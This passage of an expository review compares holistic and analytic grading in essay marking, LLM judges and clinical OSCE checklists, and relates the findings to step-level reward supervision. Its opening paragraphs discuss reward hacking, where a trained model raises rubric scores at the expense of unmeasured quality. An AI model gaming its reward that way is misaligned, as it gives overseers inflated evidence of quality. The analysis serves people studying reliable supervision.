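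A language model doesn't have limited working hours, but training can produce the same substitution, because in an answer of limited length, sentences that satisfy one criterion leave less room for others. Reward hacking can worsen the loss on those other criteria. Scoring every step doesn't remove the problem, because some quality of each step may still go unmeasured, such as whether a cited rule is the relevant one. The equivalent of a fixed salary would be to leave the model's existing behaviour alone on the dimensions that nobody can grade well.

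In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should also put easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak ones. For the hospital argument, this suggests training one system with strong rewards for finding the facts and the policy, and a second with much weaker rewards for weighing the patient's interests. That would avoid the competition between the two kinds of step, although somebody would still have to judge how well the second system weighs those interests.

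### What studies should find if the theory is right

When one grader scores every part of a work, lengthening the rubric should improve reliability only a little, and adding a second grader should improve it more. The scores for different parts should correlate almost as strongly as their reliability allows. The exception should be work whose parts differ in kind and whose scores each rest on many observations, as when candidates complete a series of separate tasks and a different examiner marks each one. If single graders with long rubrics produce distinct and repeatable score profiles, halo is a smaller problem than the effective-number formula implies.

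Step scores should improve training mainly when most of them are right and their errors are unrelated. If about a quarter of the scores are wrong, the errors could cancel the benefit for a ten-step argument, and a smaller fraction could be enough if the errors are related. Researchers can use a panel of experts to estimate the error rate, but only relative to the panel's own view.

Outcome rewards should work almost as well as step rewards when correct steps nearly guarantee a good result and the result is easy to check. They should do worse than step rewards when bad reasoning can still lead to a good result. If the overall grade is unreliable, step scores could do better simply because some steps are easier to judge than the whole, and most of that gain should come from the factual steps.

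Finally, rewarding a set of criteria should raise scores on those criteria more than it raises quality, and the gap should widen as training continues. Qualities outside the rubric should decline unless improving the rewarded ones also improves them. A study can detect these effects only if it also measures something the reward left out.

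## Studies that score the same work by parts and as a whole

Some studies compare scoring by parts with scoring as a whole by applying both methods to the same work. Because these studies have no answer key, they rely on how well graders agree with one another or with the average of a larger panel. Most of the evidence comes from student essays, which schools mark in large numbers.

### Fifty-three readers of the same essays

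*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) had a large influence on analytic essay scales. The study collected grades for 300 papers by college freshmen from 53 readers, who included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. The readers were given no scale and graded by their own standards. Nine grades were available, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, while none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

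At that level of agreement a single grade is close to useless, but an average of many grades is not. If two readers correlate at r, the reliability of the average of n readers is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a single reader's scores have a reliability of r = 0.31, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.69 for the average of five readers' scores and 0.90 for the average of twenty. The formula treats any bias that all the readers share as if it were quality.

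Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. More than half of the variation in grades was random or personal to one reader, and most of the remaining systematic disagreement came from five "schools of thought". One school cared most about ideas, and the others about organisation, wording, mechanics, and style or "flavor". Diederich later developed an analytic scale with similar criteria. Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, dates that scale to 1966 and argues that both the scale and the factor analysis should be reinterpreted in light of Diederich's unpublished papers.

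The factor analysis showed that different people value different things in an essay. An analytic scale requires one person to judge the five things separately. The study could not test whether people can do this, because each of the 53 readers gave only one grade per paper.

### Whether separate scores bring graders closer together

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to one of two grading methods. All graded the same four 12-year-olds, who had each written four short texts in English. The 13 teachers in the analytic group received one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each text, and then gave each pupil an overall grade. The 11 in the holistic group received everything at once and gave only the overall grade. Pairs of teachers in the analytic group agreed on a pupil's overall grade 66% of the time, compared with 46% in the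 holistic group. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for the analytic group and 0.41 for the holistic group.

The difference is large but rests on little data, since each teacher gave only four overall grades. The significance test treats every pair of teachers as a separate observation, although each teacher belongs to ten or more pairs. The 91 pairs reported for the analytic group would require 14 teachers, not 13. The analytic group also had a semester to get to know the pupils' writing.

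The teachers disagreed mostly about where to set the grade boundaries. In both groups, teachers ranked the pupils almost identically, with average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94, and pairs of teachers were within one grade of each other 94% and 90% of the time. The two groups' written justifications mentioned much the same strengths and weaknesses. Grading each assignment first probably helped because it gave the teachers four grades to combine, which left less room for their own views of what an overall B requires.

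Unusually, "analytic" scoring in this study means grading separate assignments rather than applying several criteria to one text, so each grade draws on new evidence. In theory, part scores should help most in this case, and the result is weak evidence about applying five criteria to a single essay.

In *Analytic or holistic*, a larger follow-up, Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021) randomly assigned 74 teachers to the two methods in either English or mathematics. Analytic grading again produced more agreement, but the effect was statistically significant only in English. Teachers in the holistic groups referred more often to the grading criteria when justifying their grades, while those in the analytic groups much more often cited grade levels without naming any criterion. Some teachers in the analytic groups may have been averaging their earlier grades instead of judging the work again, which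 would raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement of the pupils.

Han and Huang (2017), in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, studied criteria within a single essay. Ten trained raters at a Turkish university scored 36 argumentative essays holistically and then, three weeks later, scored the same essays on five weighted criteria: grammar, content, organisation, style and mechanics. The two methods split the variance in total scores as follows:

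| Source of variance | Holistic | Analytic |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Differences in rater severity | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| Rater's reaction to a particular essay, and random error | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The analytic rubric roughly halved the differences in severity between raters, but their reactions to individual essays became more varied. These changes nearly cancelled out, so one rater's score had a dependability (a reliability coefficient that also counts severity as error) of 0.43 under holistic scoring and 0.41 under analytic scoring. With ten raters, the figures were 0.88 and 0.87. If only the ranking of the essays matters, severity no longer counts as error, and the coefficient for one rater, calculated from the same variances, is 0.52 under holistic scoring and 0.45 under analytic scoring.

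Adding a second holistic rater raised dependability from 0.43 to 0.60, while replacing one overall score with five separate ones did not raise it. Generalizability theory predicts this when most of the error comes from the rater's reaction to the whole essay. The study has weaknesses. The holistic round always came first, and eight of the ten raters were used to holistic marking. The instructors had also deliberately selected strong, middling and weak essays, which makes any method look more reliable. The analysis covers only total scores, so it can't show whether the five criteria produced useful profiles.

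Other comparisons have had mixed results. Han and Huang describe a 2008 study by Khaled Barkaoui in which 60 raters scored 24 essays. Raters agreed with each other more when they scored holistically, but individual raters, especially novices, were more consistent with themselves when they used an analytic scale. Klein and colleagues (1998) found analytic scores more reliable in science, where performance tasks often have parts that are plainly right or wrong. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) reports that Klein and colleagues also found that holistic scoring was faster and that most analytic scores correlated very highly with the holistic ones.

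A rubric of either kind does not guarantee agreement. Jönsson and Balan report that a 2007 review of rubric research by Jonsson and Svingby found most assessments below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. In a later review, Brookhart and Chen were more optimistic about reliability, provided that the criteria are clear and focused and the raters are well trained.

Some criteria are much harder to agree on than others. In *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman had six experienced teachers use shared rubrics to rate 74 students' oral performances in mathematics on method, reasoning and communication. The teachers were very confident in their scores, but exact agreement was low, particularly on reasoning and communication. So graders can disagree widely about the quality of reasoning even in a subject with known answers.

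### Separating halo from real correlation

Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920 after noticing that ratings of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were highly correlated. High correlations alone do not prove halo, since good writers tend to do several things well. To measure halo, researchers need to know how strongly the qualities would correlate if raters' views of one quality did not influence their scores for another.

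Lai and colleagues obtained this by giving each quality to different people. Their raters scored 2,000 expository essays by seventh-graders, on a scale from 0 to 3. Four groups of about 40 raters each scored a single trait: development of ideas, organisation, voice or conventions (such as spelling and grammar). A fifth group scored all four traits, and a sixth gave holistic scores. Two raters from every group read each essay, and the researchers added their scores together. The trait scores then correlated as follows:

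| Traits | Scored by different raters | Scored by the same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Every correlation is higher when the same people score both traits. The size of the halo becomes clearer once measurement error is taken into account. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

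observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

When different raters scored development and organisation, each summed score had a reliability of about 0.67, so the observed correlation of 0.56 implies a true correlation of about 0.84. When the same raters scored both traits, the reliabilities were about 0.60 and 0.65. With independent errors, the observed correlation could not exceed 0.62, even if the traits were perfectly correlated. The observed correlation was 0.73, so the errors must have been correlated.

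The same calculation for all six pairs gives an average correlation of roughly 0.46 between a rater's errors on two traits. By the formula for the effective number of judgements, four scores from one rater are worth about 1.7 independent ones. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the true correlations were the same for all groups of raters and that different raters did not share errors. Scoring four traits also made each score less repeatable. Voice scores correlated at 0.47 between two raters who scored only voice, compared with 0.39 between two who scored all four traits.

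Even with the halo effect removed, the scores did not separate into four distinct skills. Lai and colleagues compared statistical models with different numbers of factors, using only the holistic scores and the scores from the single-trait groups. Which model fit best depended on the measure of fit. Four factors were best by one measure, but in that model voice and organisation correlated at 0.99. The researchers concluded that the scores contained at best two distinguishable factors, conventions and everything else, which correlated at 0.85. Simulations based on Haberman's test suggest that separate scores stop being worth reporting when their correlation exceeds about that level.

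Another of their models divides the variance in scores into what is due to traits and what is due to "methods", meaning whatever the scores from one scoring arrangement have in common. For the group that scored every trait, the method variance was four to six times as large as the variance of any trait. Halo probably explains only part of this, because a similar method factor appeared in the groups that scored one trait each, where halo between scores could not occur. The two method factors correlated at 0.91, so both may largely reflect the general quality of the essay, which any attentive reader would notice.

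Organisation contributed most to the shared variance in the fifth group and conventions least. Organisation may have the strongest influence on a reader's overall impression, or the result may be an effect of order. The raters had trained on development first, then organisation, voice and conventions, but they could score in any order, and nobody recorded the order they used. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that randomises the order. The same problem affects step-level graders, who almost always read step 1 before step 5. Conventions also has the clearest rules, so its relative independence is more encouraging for grading factual steps than for grading steps that weigh values.

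The raters were not randomly assigned to groups, and they all marked answers to a single question. But the design is stronger than the usual one, in which the same raters score every trait and the researcher can't tell a halo effect from a real correlation between traits.

### When the layout of a rubric produces the pattern

Halo-like patterns can also come from the rubric. Western Australia's state writing test used a rubric with nine criteria, most with the same number of levels. In one year about 87,000 students took the test, and their total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for scoring 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of the students had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The same students' reading and mathematics scores showed no such clusters.

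The obvious explanation was a halo effect, especially as the raters had to give an overall judgement before they scored the criteria. The test's researchers checked this by dropping the overall judgement and giving each criterion to a different rater, so that nine people marked every script without seeing one another's scores, but the pattern remained. The researchers then looked for overlap in the descriptions of the criteria. For example, one criterion rewarded a story with a beginning and a complication, while another rewarded two or more related ideas, which any such story has almost by definition. Rewriting these descriptions reduced the clustering only modestly.

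Finally they abandoned the grid, read about 100 scripts, and counted how many levels of quality they could distinguish on each criterion. They found three for paragraphing and seven each for vocabulary and sentence structure. With the new rubric, the scores of about 72,000 students formed a single smooth peak. The three peaks had appeared in each of the five years before the change and in none of the three years after it.

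The researchers' explanation is that a grid forces raters to make distinctions they can't see on some criteria and ignore real ones on others. When the levels don't match anything in the text, raters fall back on a general impression or repeat a familiar score. This would also explain why separate raters produced the same pattern, since they all used the same badly fitting levels.

The study compared different years rather than randomised groups, and the new rubric changed the wording as well as the number of levels. A smooth distribution is also weak evidence that the raters judged each criterion independently. A rater who scores every criterion two-thirds of the way up its scale will give 2 out of 3 for paragraphing and about 5 out of 7 for vocabulary. The halo effect would be as strong as before, but the totals would no longer cluster at multiples of nine.

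Even so, the finding matters for step-level scoring, which usually applies one scale to every step. In the hospital argument, the claim that the syringe held ten times the prescribed dose is either true or false. The prediction about the patient's trust can be more or less probable, and there may be several defensible ways to weigh her interest in knowing against her worry. A 1-to-5 scale would have too many levels for the factual claim, so graders would have to invent meanings for 2, 3 and 4.

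The problem did not show in the index of internal reliability, which was 0.96 for the grid and 0.94 for its replacement. Halo makes scores on different criteria more alike, and this type of index counts that similarity as consistency.

### AI graders under both methods

The Western Australian result and the studies of AI graders give reason to doubt that AI graders avoid halo, even when a developer asks about each criterion in a separate request so that the model has no memory of its other scores.

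Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight language models, including the now fairly old Llama 3.1 family, on three collections of essays. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The highest kappa was 0.60 on the collection scored holistically, 0.41 on the one scored on three traits and 0.32 on the one scored on six. The collections also differ in their writers, scales and human raters, so the drop can't be attributed to analytic scoring alone.

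The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret, since each comparison uses the same essays. The full scoring guide raised the best model's agreement on the holistic task from 0.53 to 0.60. On the six-trait task, the same model's agreement fell from 0.32 with a prompt that gave only the trait names and the scale to 0.24 with the full guide. The models also consistently marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. A small set of human-marked essays is enough to detect and correct this kind of offset, but detecting biases on content and organisation usually takes much larger sets.

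Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, directly compared trait and holistic scoring of the same work. They used 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English, that 80 people had scored as a whole and on ten traits. They kept the 12 raters who scored consistently on every trait, adjusted their scores for severity, and used the results as the reference. Then they asked three language models for trait scores and, separately, for holistic scores, and checked how well each kind of score predicted the reference trait scores. Each cell in the table gives the correlation for the grader's score on that trait, followed by the correlation for the grader's holistic score.

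| Grader | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.72 |

For GPT-4.1 and the human raters, the overall score predicted each of these traits better than the score meant to measure it. For the two open-weight models, asking about complexity or logicality helped slightly, but asking about willingness to communicate made the prediction much worse.

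The reference scores explain much of this. For these three traits, they correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the holistic reference, so separate trait scores could add almost nothing. The human raters had scored each essay as a whole before scoring its traits, and averaging their scores would not remove any halo effect this caused. A grader can therefore score very well on such a benchmark without distinguishing the traits.

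Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether a grader can find the strengths and weaknesses within one writer's profile. They put all traits on a common scale. If a writer averages 1.0 across the ten traits but gets 0.2 for logicality, the gap is 0.8, and logicality counts as a weakness if that gap is unusually large compared with other writers' gaps. The grader has to flag the same traits as the reference. Out of 100, where uninformative flagging scores about 12, GPT-4.1 scored 34 for weaknesses and 32 for strengths, while a single human rater scored 31 and 35. Two human raters together did better on average than any model.

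These scores are clearly above chance but low, given correlations of up to 0.85 between GPT-4.1's trait scores and the reference. The human figures may be slightly inflated, because the rater being tested was one of the 12 whose ratings produced the reference. For step-level supervision, the equivalent test is whether a grader can pick out the weakest step within one argument. A step scorer that only recognises good arguments would give high scores to most of their steps. Its scores could correlate well with a panel's step scores and still be useless for finding a mistake.

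Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two ways of applying a rubric with more recent models. Their language-model judges either received one criterion per request or read the whole rubric at once and returned a verdict on each criterion. The test material was 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven public benchmarks with human judgements. The texts included chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, learner essays and dialogues. The study's main purpose was to compare these judges with "decision models", cheaper systems that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without an explanation.

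The study's main conclusions were the same whether the language-model judges scored criteria separately or together. Jev, a decision model, differed significantly from these judges in accuracy in 8 of 27 comparisons when they scored one criterion at a time, and in 7 of 27 when they scored whole rubrics. Scoring criteria separately cost about 1.8 times as much as scoring them together for the OpenAI and Google judges, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek's.

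Developers often judge criteria separately to avoid halo, but this result suggests that doing so may improve accuracy only slightly. The result does not show that judging the whole rubric at once is free of halo. A judge could get as many verdicts right in both modes and still make more similar errors across the criteria of one text when it reads them together. Separate requests also can't remove an influence that comes from the text itself. If fluent prose makes a model more lenient, it will do so in every request.

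### Comparing whole works in pairs

Comparative judgement avoids both rubrics and scores. A judge sees two whole works and decides which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices by many judges into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who described it in 1927, and it is now the main alternative to rubrics for holistic assessment. In the usual model, each work has a quality value, and the chance that a judge prefers work A to work B depends on the difference d between their values:

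chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If A and B are equally good, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. Language model developers often use the same formula to train reward models on people's preferences between two answers.

This design removes the effect of differences in severity, since harsh and lenient judges alike must choose one of the two works. Those differences accounted for 18% of the variance in Han and Huang's holistic scores. The design also removes the kind of disagreement that Jönsson and Balan found, where teachers agreed on the order of the pupils but not on their grades. However, it requires many decisions. Verhavert and colleagues (2019) pooled 49 comparative-judgement assessments and estimated that each work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

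Some studies have reported very high reliabilities from an adaptive version, in which software pairs works that appear similar in quality. Such pairs seem efficient because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one yields little information. Alastair Pollitt, who developed this version, reported a reliability of 0.96 for essays by children aged 9 to 11. But in 2015 Tom Bramley, of the exam board Cambridge Assessment, used simulations to show that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient, which can be high even when the judges choose at random.

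The inflation comes from the way the coefficient is calculated:

reliability = 1 − (average error variance of the estimates / total variance of the estimates)

If judges toss a coin to choose between equally good essays, some essays will win their early comparisons by luck, and the software will then pair them with other lucky winners. An essay that wins three comparisons and loses one against opponents with an estimated value of 0 gets an estimate of ln 3, or about 1.1. The same record against opponents with an estimated value of 1 gives it about 2.1. Luck in the early rounds therefore spreads the estimates further apart.

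If essays of equal quality are each compared 16 times, the error variance is about 0.25. With random pairs, the variance of the estimates is also about 0.25, so the reliability is correctly close to zero. If adaptive pairing doubles the standard deviation of the estimates, their variance rises to 1.0 and the formula gives a reliability of 0.75. The actual inflation depends on the pairing rule and on how much the works differ, so a high coefficient from an adaptive study might be roughly right or badly wrong. A better check is to divide the judges into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices and correlate the two scales.

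Comparative judgement can also be used to check a rubric. For the redesigned writing rubric in Western Australia, 20 judges each compared about 100 pairs of scripts, and the resulting scale correlated at 0.92 with the rubric scores. This supports the rubric's total scores but does not show whether the separate criteria measured different things.

The same limitation applies to reasoning. When a judge prefers one version of the hospital argument to another, the preference doesn't show whether the difference lies in the facts, the prediction or the weighing of interests. An experimenter could isolate step 4 by giving judges two versions that differ only in that step. Each step tested would need a new pair, but the judges would not have to score a value judgement out of ten.

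### What agreement can hide

Graders can give the same score without agreeing about the work. For example, one examiner might pass a thesis for its method and another for its writing. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024) is an interview study on this question with ten examiners of undergraduate theses. Analytic scores can reveal accidental agreement that holistic scores can't show, which is a reason to collect part scores even where they don't make the total more reliable.

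Graders can also produce scores that are reliable but not valid when they share a preference for something superficial. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) found that the mechanics of a student's writing influenced raters more than its content did, even when the raters used a rubric.

Agreement among AI judges is particularly hard to interpret. On all seven benchmark samples with graded rather than yes-or-no criteria, the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For learner essays, their average agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the labels, on a kappa scale. On Jev's 84 most confident errors in these samples, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. A developer without human labels would have seen near-unanimous agreement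 on these wrong answers and trusted them most.

"Wrong" here means different from the human labels, which have their own problems. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that were not in the written criteria. In one of the benchmarks, people had rated answers to questions from an internet forum. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a forum user had written the answer matched 68% of the human labels. None of the AI judges, all of which had read the answers, was significantly more accurate than that rule.

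## Clinical examinations tested on people of known expertise

Without an answer key, a scoring method can be tested by checking whether graders agree, or whether the scores correctly rank people whose skill is already known. Medical educators have used the second test to compare checklists of actions with overall ratings. These checklists resemble step-level supervision more closely than essay rubrics do, because each item is an action the candidate takes during the task.

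### How the examination works

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through timed stations, each with its own task. At many stations they meet a simulated patient, who has learned to present the same symptoms and history to every candidate. At others they might stitch an artificial wound or interpret an X-ray. Ronald Harden and colleagues described the format in 1975, and medical and veterinary schools now use it widely.

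Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, describe a typical examination of this kind at a Saudi medical college. Students had six minutes at each of ten stations. An examiner ticked off actions on a checklist while the student worked, then gave a global rating from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent). A checklist item might be "asks about alcohol", traditionally marked yes or no. A global rating is the examiner's judgement of how well the candidate did overall, or in some broad respect such as the organisation of the interview.

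If either score measures clinical skill, experienced doctors should outscore residents (qualified doctors in specialist training), and residents should outscore students. Comparing these groups can reveal errors that examiners share. If all the examiners wrongly reward thoroughness, for example, their scores may agree but put the groups in the wrong order. But a group comparison can't show whether an examiner was right to tick a particular checklist item for a particular candidate.

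### Experienced doctors with the lowest checklist scores

The best-known result of this kind comes from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. The participants were 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians. Each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes. An examiner completed a yes-or-no checklist of the interview's content and a global rating of how the participant conducted it. The family physicians scored significantly higher than both other groups on the global ratings but significantly lower on the checklists.

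The usual explanation is that experts need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis. Suppose a patient complains of exhaustion. A student who has learned a standard list asks about sleep, appetite, weight, alcohol, medication, thyroid trouble and family history. An experienced doctor hears that the patient wakes at four every morning and no longer enjoys anything, suspects depression, and asks about suicidal thoughts. The doctor gets fewer ticks on the checklist, although each question did more to establish the diagnosis.

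The study supports this explanation only in part. Participants also gave one diagnosis after two minutes and another at the end. Accuracy improved in every group, but the groups did not differ significantly. If the physicians had been taking a shortcut to the right answer, they should have been ahead at two minutes. The samples were too small to rule out such a lead, since comparing two groups of 14 is likely to detect a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more.

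Another possible explanation is that the physicians left out questions they should have asked. The clerks were probably also more used to this kind of examination, and candidates change their behaviour when they know how examiners will score them. The checklist covered what participants asked and the global rating covered how they asked it, so the two scores could differ even if both were accurate.

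Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked directly for signs of expertise. They videotaped interviews by groups of the same three kinds and sizes and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. The rest included summaries, expressions of empathy and information for the patient, none of which earns credit on a checklist that only counts questions. But when the researchers plotted the utterances over time, only the use of summary statements differed significantly between groups. They concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to count and classify, so adding a few "expert" items to the checklist would probably not have solved the problem.

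### Is the reversal typical?

The 1999 study led many medical educators to believe that checklists can't detect growing expertise. In *Are Rating Scales Really Better than Checklists for Measuring Increasing Levels of Expertise?* (2019), Wood and Pugh point out that this belief rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the other 13 fitted neither pattern.

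This is good evidence that checklists can measure progress during training. It is weaker evidence against the 1999 result, because the drop in checklist scores appeared among practising physicians, and Wood and Pugh tested only residents. Scores could rise for several years as trainees learn, then fall as physicians start to take the shortcuts that come with long practice.

In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) had 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants, who were experienced specialists, make ultrasound recordings of the same healthy man's heart. An expert scored the recordings without knowing who had made them. The median checklist score, out of 440, was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. Checklist scores correlated with level of expertise at 0.74, and global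 ratings at 0.76.

The consultants probably did well on this checklist for two reasons. Its items were graded from 1 to 5, so a better image earned more points, and national guidelines required every image on the list, so the consultants could not legitimately skip any. In a diagnostic interview, by contrast, one answer can make the next five questions unnecessary. Checklists therefore seem safer for tasks where a competent person would complete every item than for tasks where part of the skill is deciding what to leave out.

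The largest body of evidence comes almost entirely from studies of technical skills such as surgery and endoscopy. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees in all, that used both methods on the same simulated tasks. Checklists and ratings usually distinguished levels of training equally well, and where one was better, it was typically the rating. The review left out examinations with simulated patients, as Sherbino notes in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, and Ilgen and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to cognitive tasks.

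### Training as a stand-in for skill

All these comparisons assume that more training means more skill. Nielsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which competence at heart ultrasound was unrelated to how long doctors had trained or how many scans they had done. If that is right, a score could measure competence well and still fail to rise with training.

A score can also rise with training without measuring quality. In the ultrasound study, scan time correlated with expertise at −0.76, as strongly as the expert's global rating did. By this test, scan time would be as valid a measure as either scoring method, even though a fast scan can be a poor one. Cook (2015) argues in *Much ado about differences* that comparing experts with novices adds little to the case for a score's validity. Such comparisons are more useful for ruling scores out, because a checklist that places experienced doctors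 below students needs an explanation. If it places them above students, it may still be measuring speed, confidence or familiarity with the equipment.

Examiners in the room may also recognise seniority, since a family physician usually looks older than a clerk and may speak with more authority. Seniority would raise a global rating more easily than it would earn a tick for a question the doctor never asked, so it could explain part of the gap in the 1999 study. Nielsen and colleagues avoided the problem by having the expert score anonymous recordings of the heart. An interview is much harder to make anonymous. A transcript hides age but also removes tone and timing, which are part of what a global rating covers.

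### Rating qualities instead of counting actions

Many global scales have several parts rather than a single holistic mark. In the studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, the average global scale had six items and the average checklist had 19. The dispute in medicine is therefore often between two kinds of analytic scoring, checklists that divide a performance into actions and multi-part global scales that divide it into qualities.

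In *Analytic Global OSCE Ratings Are Sensitive to Level of Training* (2003), Hodges and McIlroy tested ratings of empathy, coherence, verbal expression and non-verbal expression. Nineteen third-year and 38 fourth-year clerks completed ten stations. The fourth-year clerks averaged 75.5% on the combined rating and the third-year clerks 71.3%, a small but significant difference. Of the four qualities, only coherence and verbal expression were rated significantly higher in the fourth-year group. Coherence is a property of the whole interview, so a checklist item for a single question cannot record it. The combined rating had a reliability of 0.70 across stations, compared with 0.54 for the checklists.

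Regehr and colleagues (1998) had found a similar advantage for ratings in surgery. Fifty-three residents with one to six years of training performed simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global scale, while another used only the global scale. Checklist scores alone explained 58% of the variance in level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Surgeons without a checklist gave global ratings that were about as reliable and valid as those from surgeons who had just completed one.

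The researchers also had independent evaluations of the finished operations, and the results followed much the same pattern. These evaluations provide a stronger test than level of training does, because they concern what each resident produced.

In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) scored 39 medical students with checklists and another 57 with a single global rating per station, so that neither method could influence the other. The two formats were equally reliable, and their scores correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test.

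Pooled across studies, the reliability figures from Ilgen and colleagues depend heavily on what kind of consistency one asks about:

| Consistency between | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Items on the scale | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed about equally well under both methods. The global ratings look much better on the other two rows, but the figure of 0.92 may partly reflect a halo effect. The comparison between stations is also uneven, because nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale throughout but a new checklist for each task. In 39 of the 45 studies the same person completed both instruments, which probably inflated the pooled correlation of 0.76 between checklist and global scores.

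*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) found little support for the idea that checklists need less expertise from the examiner, though many schools like them for that reason. Twelve raters watched videos of 12 veterinary students performing four tasks, such as bandaging a horse and stitching skin. For experienced raters, reliability was 0.76 with checklists and 0.86 with global ratings. For raters who had never assessed such an examination, it was 0.42 and 0.70. The raters always completed the checklist first, which may have made their global ratings steadier.

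Read and colleagues also describe how a student who performs every action quickly and cleanly gets the same ticks on a yes-or-no list as one who fumbles each action until it works.

### Lists of decisive actions

One way later designers have tried to repair the checklist is to keep only the actions that help decide between diagnoses. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) started with six simulated cases and checklists of about 20 items each. Four clinicians picked the items that would distinguish between the competing diagnoses, and the researchers compared the scores of 155 final-year students on the full and shortened checklists.

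The short lists did better on most measures. The simulated patients, who completed the checklists, recorded the selected items more accurately (a kappa of 0.84 against 0.75), and those items separated strong students from weak ones more sharply. Internal consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.92, although shorter tests are normally less consistent. The generalizability coefficient barely changed, from 0.504 to 0.533, so the students' scores still depended heavily on which cases they were given. All the students were at the same stage of training, so the study can't show whether experienced doctors would score highest on a short list.

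Another approach keeps more items but groups and weights them. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe the final examination at the University of Leeds, where a station's checklist typically has 13 items. Candidates earn 2 points for washing their hands adequately and none otherwise. On a grouped item covering the patient's history of falls and risk factors for pressure ulcers, they earn 0, 1 or 4 points depending on how well they explore these topics. Examiners see only letters for each level of performance, so the weights can't influence their choice.

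Homer and colleagues rescored one year's results with a simpler scheme in which every item was worth one point. The pass or fail decision changed for eight candidates, or 3% of the year group. They describe this as about 30% of the borderline candidates, assuming that a tenth of the year group was borderline. With the original weights, reliability was slightly higher (0.69 against 0.68), and checklist scores and global grades shared slightly more of their variance (0.53 against 0.51).

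The simple scheme removed the weights and also gave no credit for partly successful answers, so either change could have moved the eight candidates. A closer match with global grades is an improvement only if the global grades are right. Frank (2006), in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, observes that doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count. A weighted list therefore depends on expert opinion as much as a global rating does, but the experts form that opinion before they see the candidate.

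### Using disagreement to find faulty stations

When an examination produces both a checklist score and a global grade, the gap between them can be informative. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, developed a way to find stations where the two conflict.

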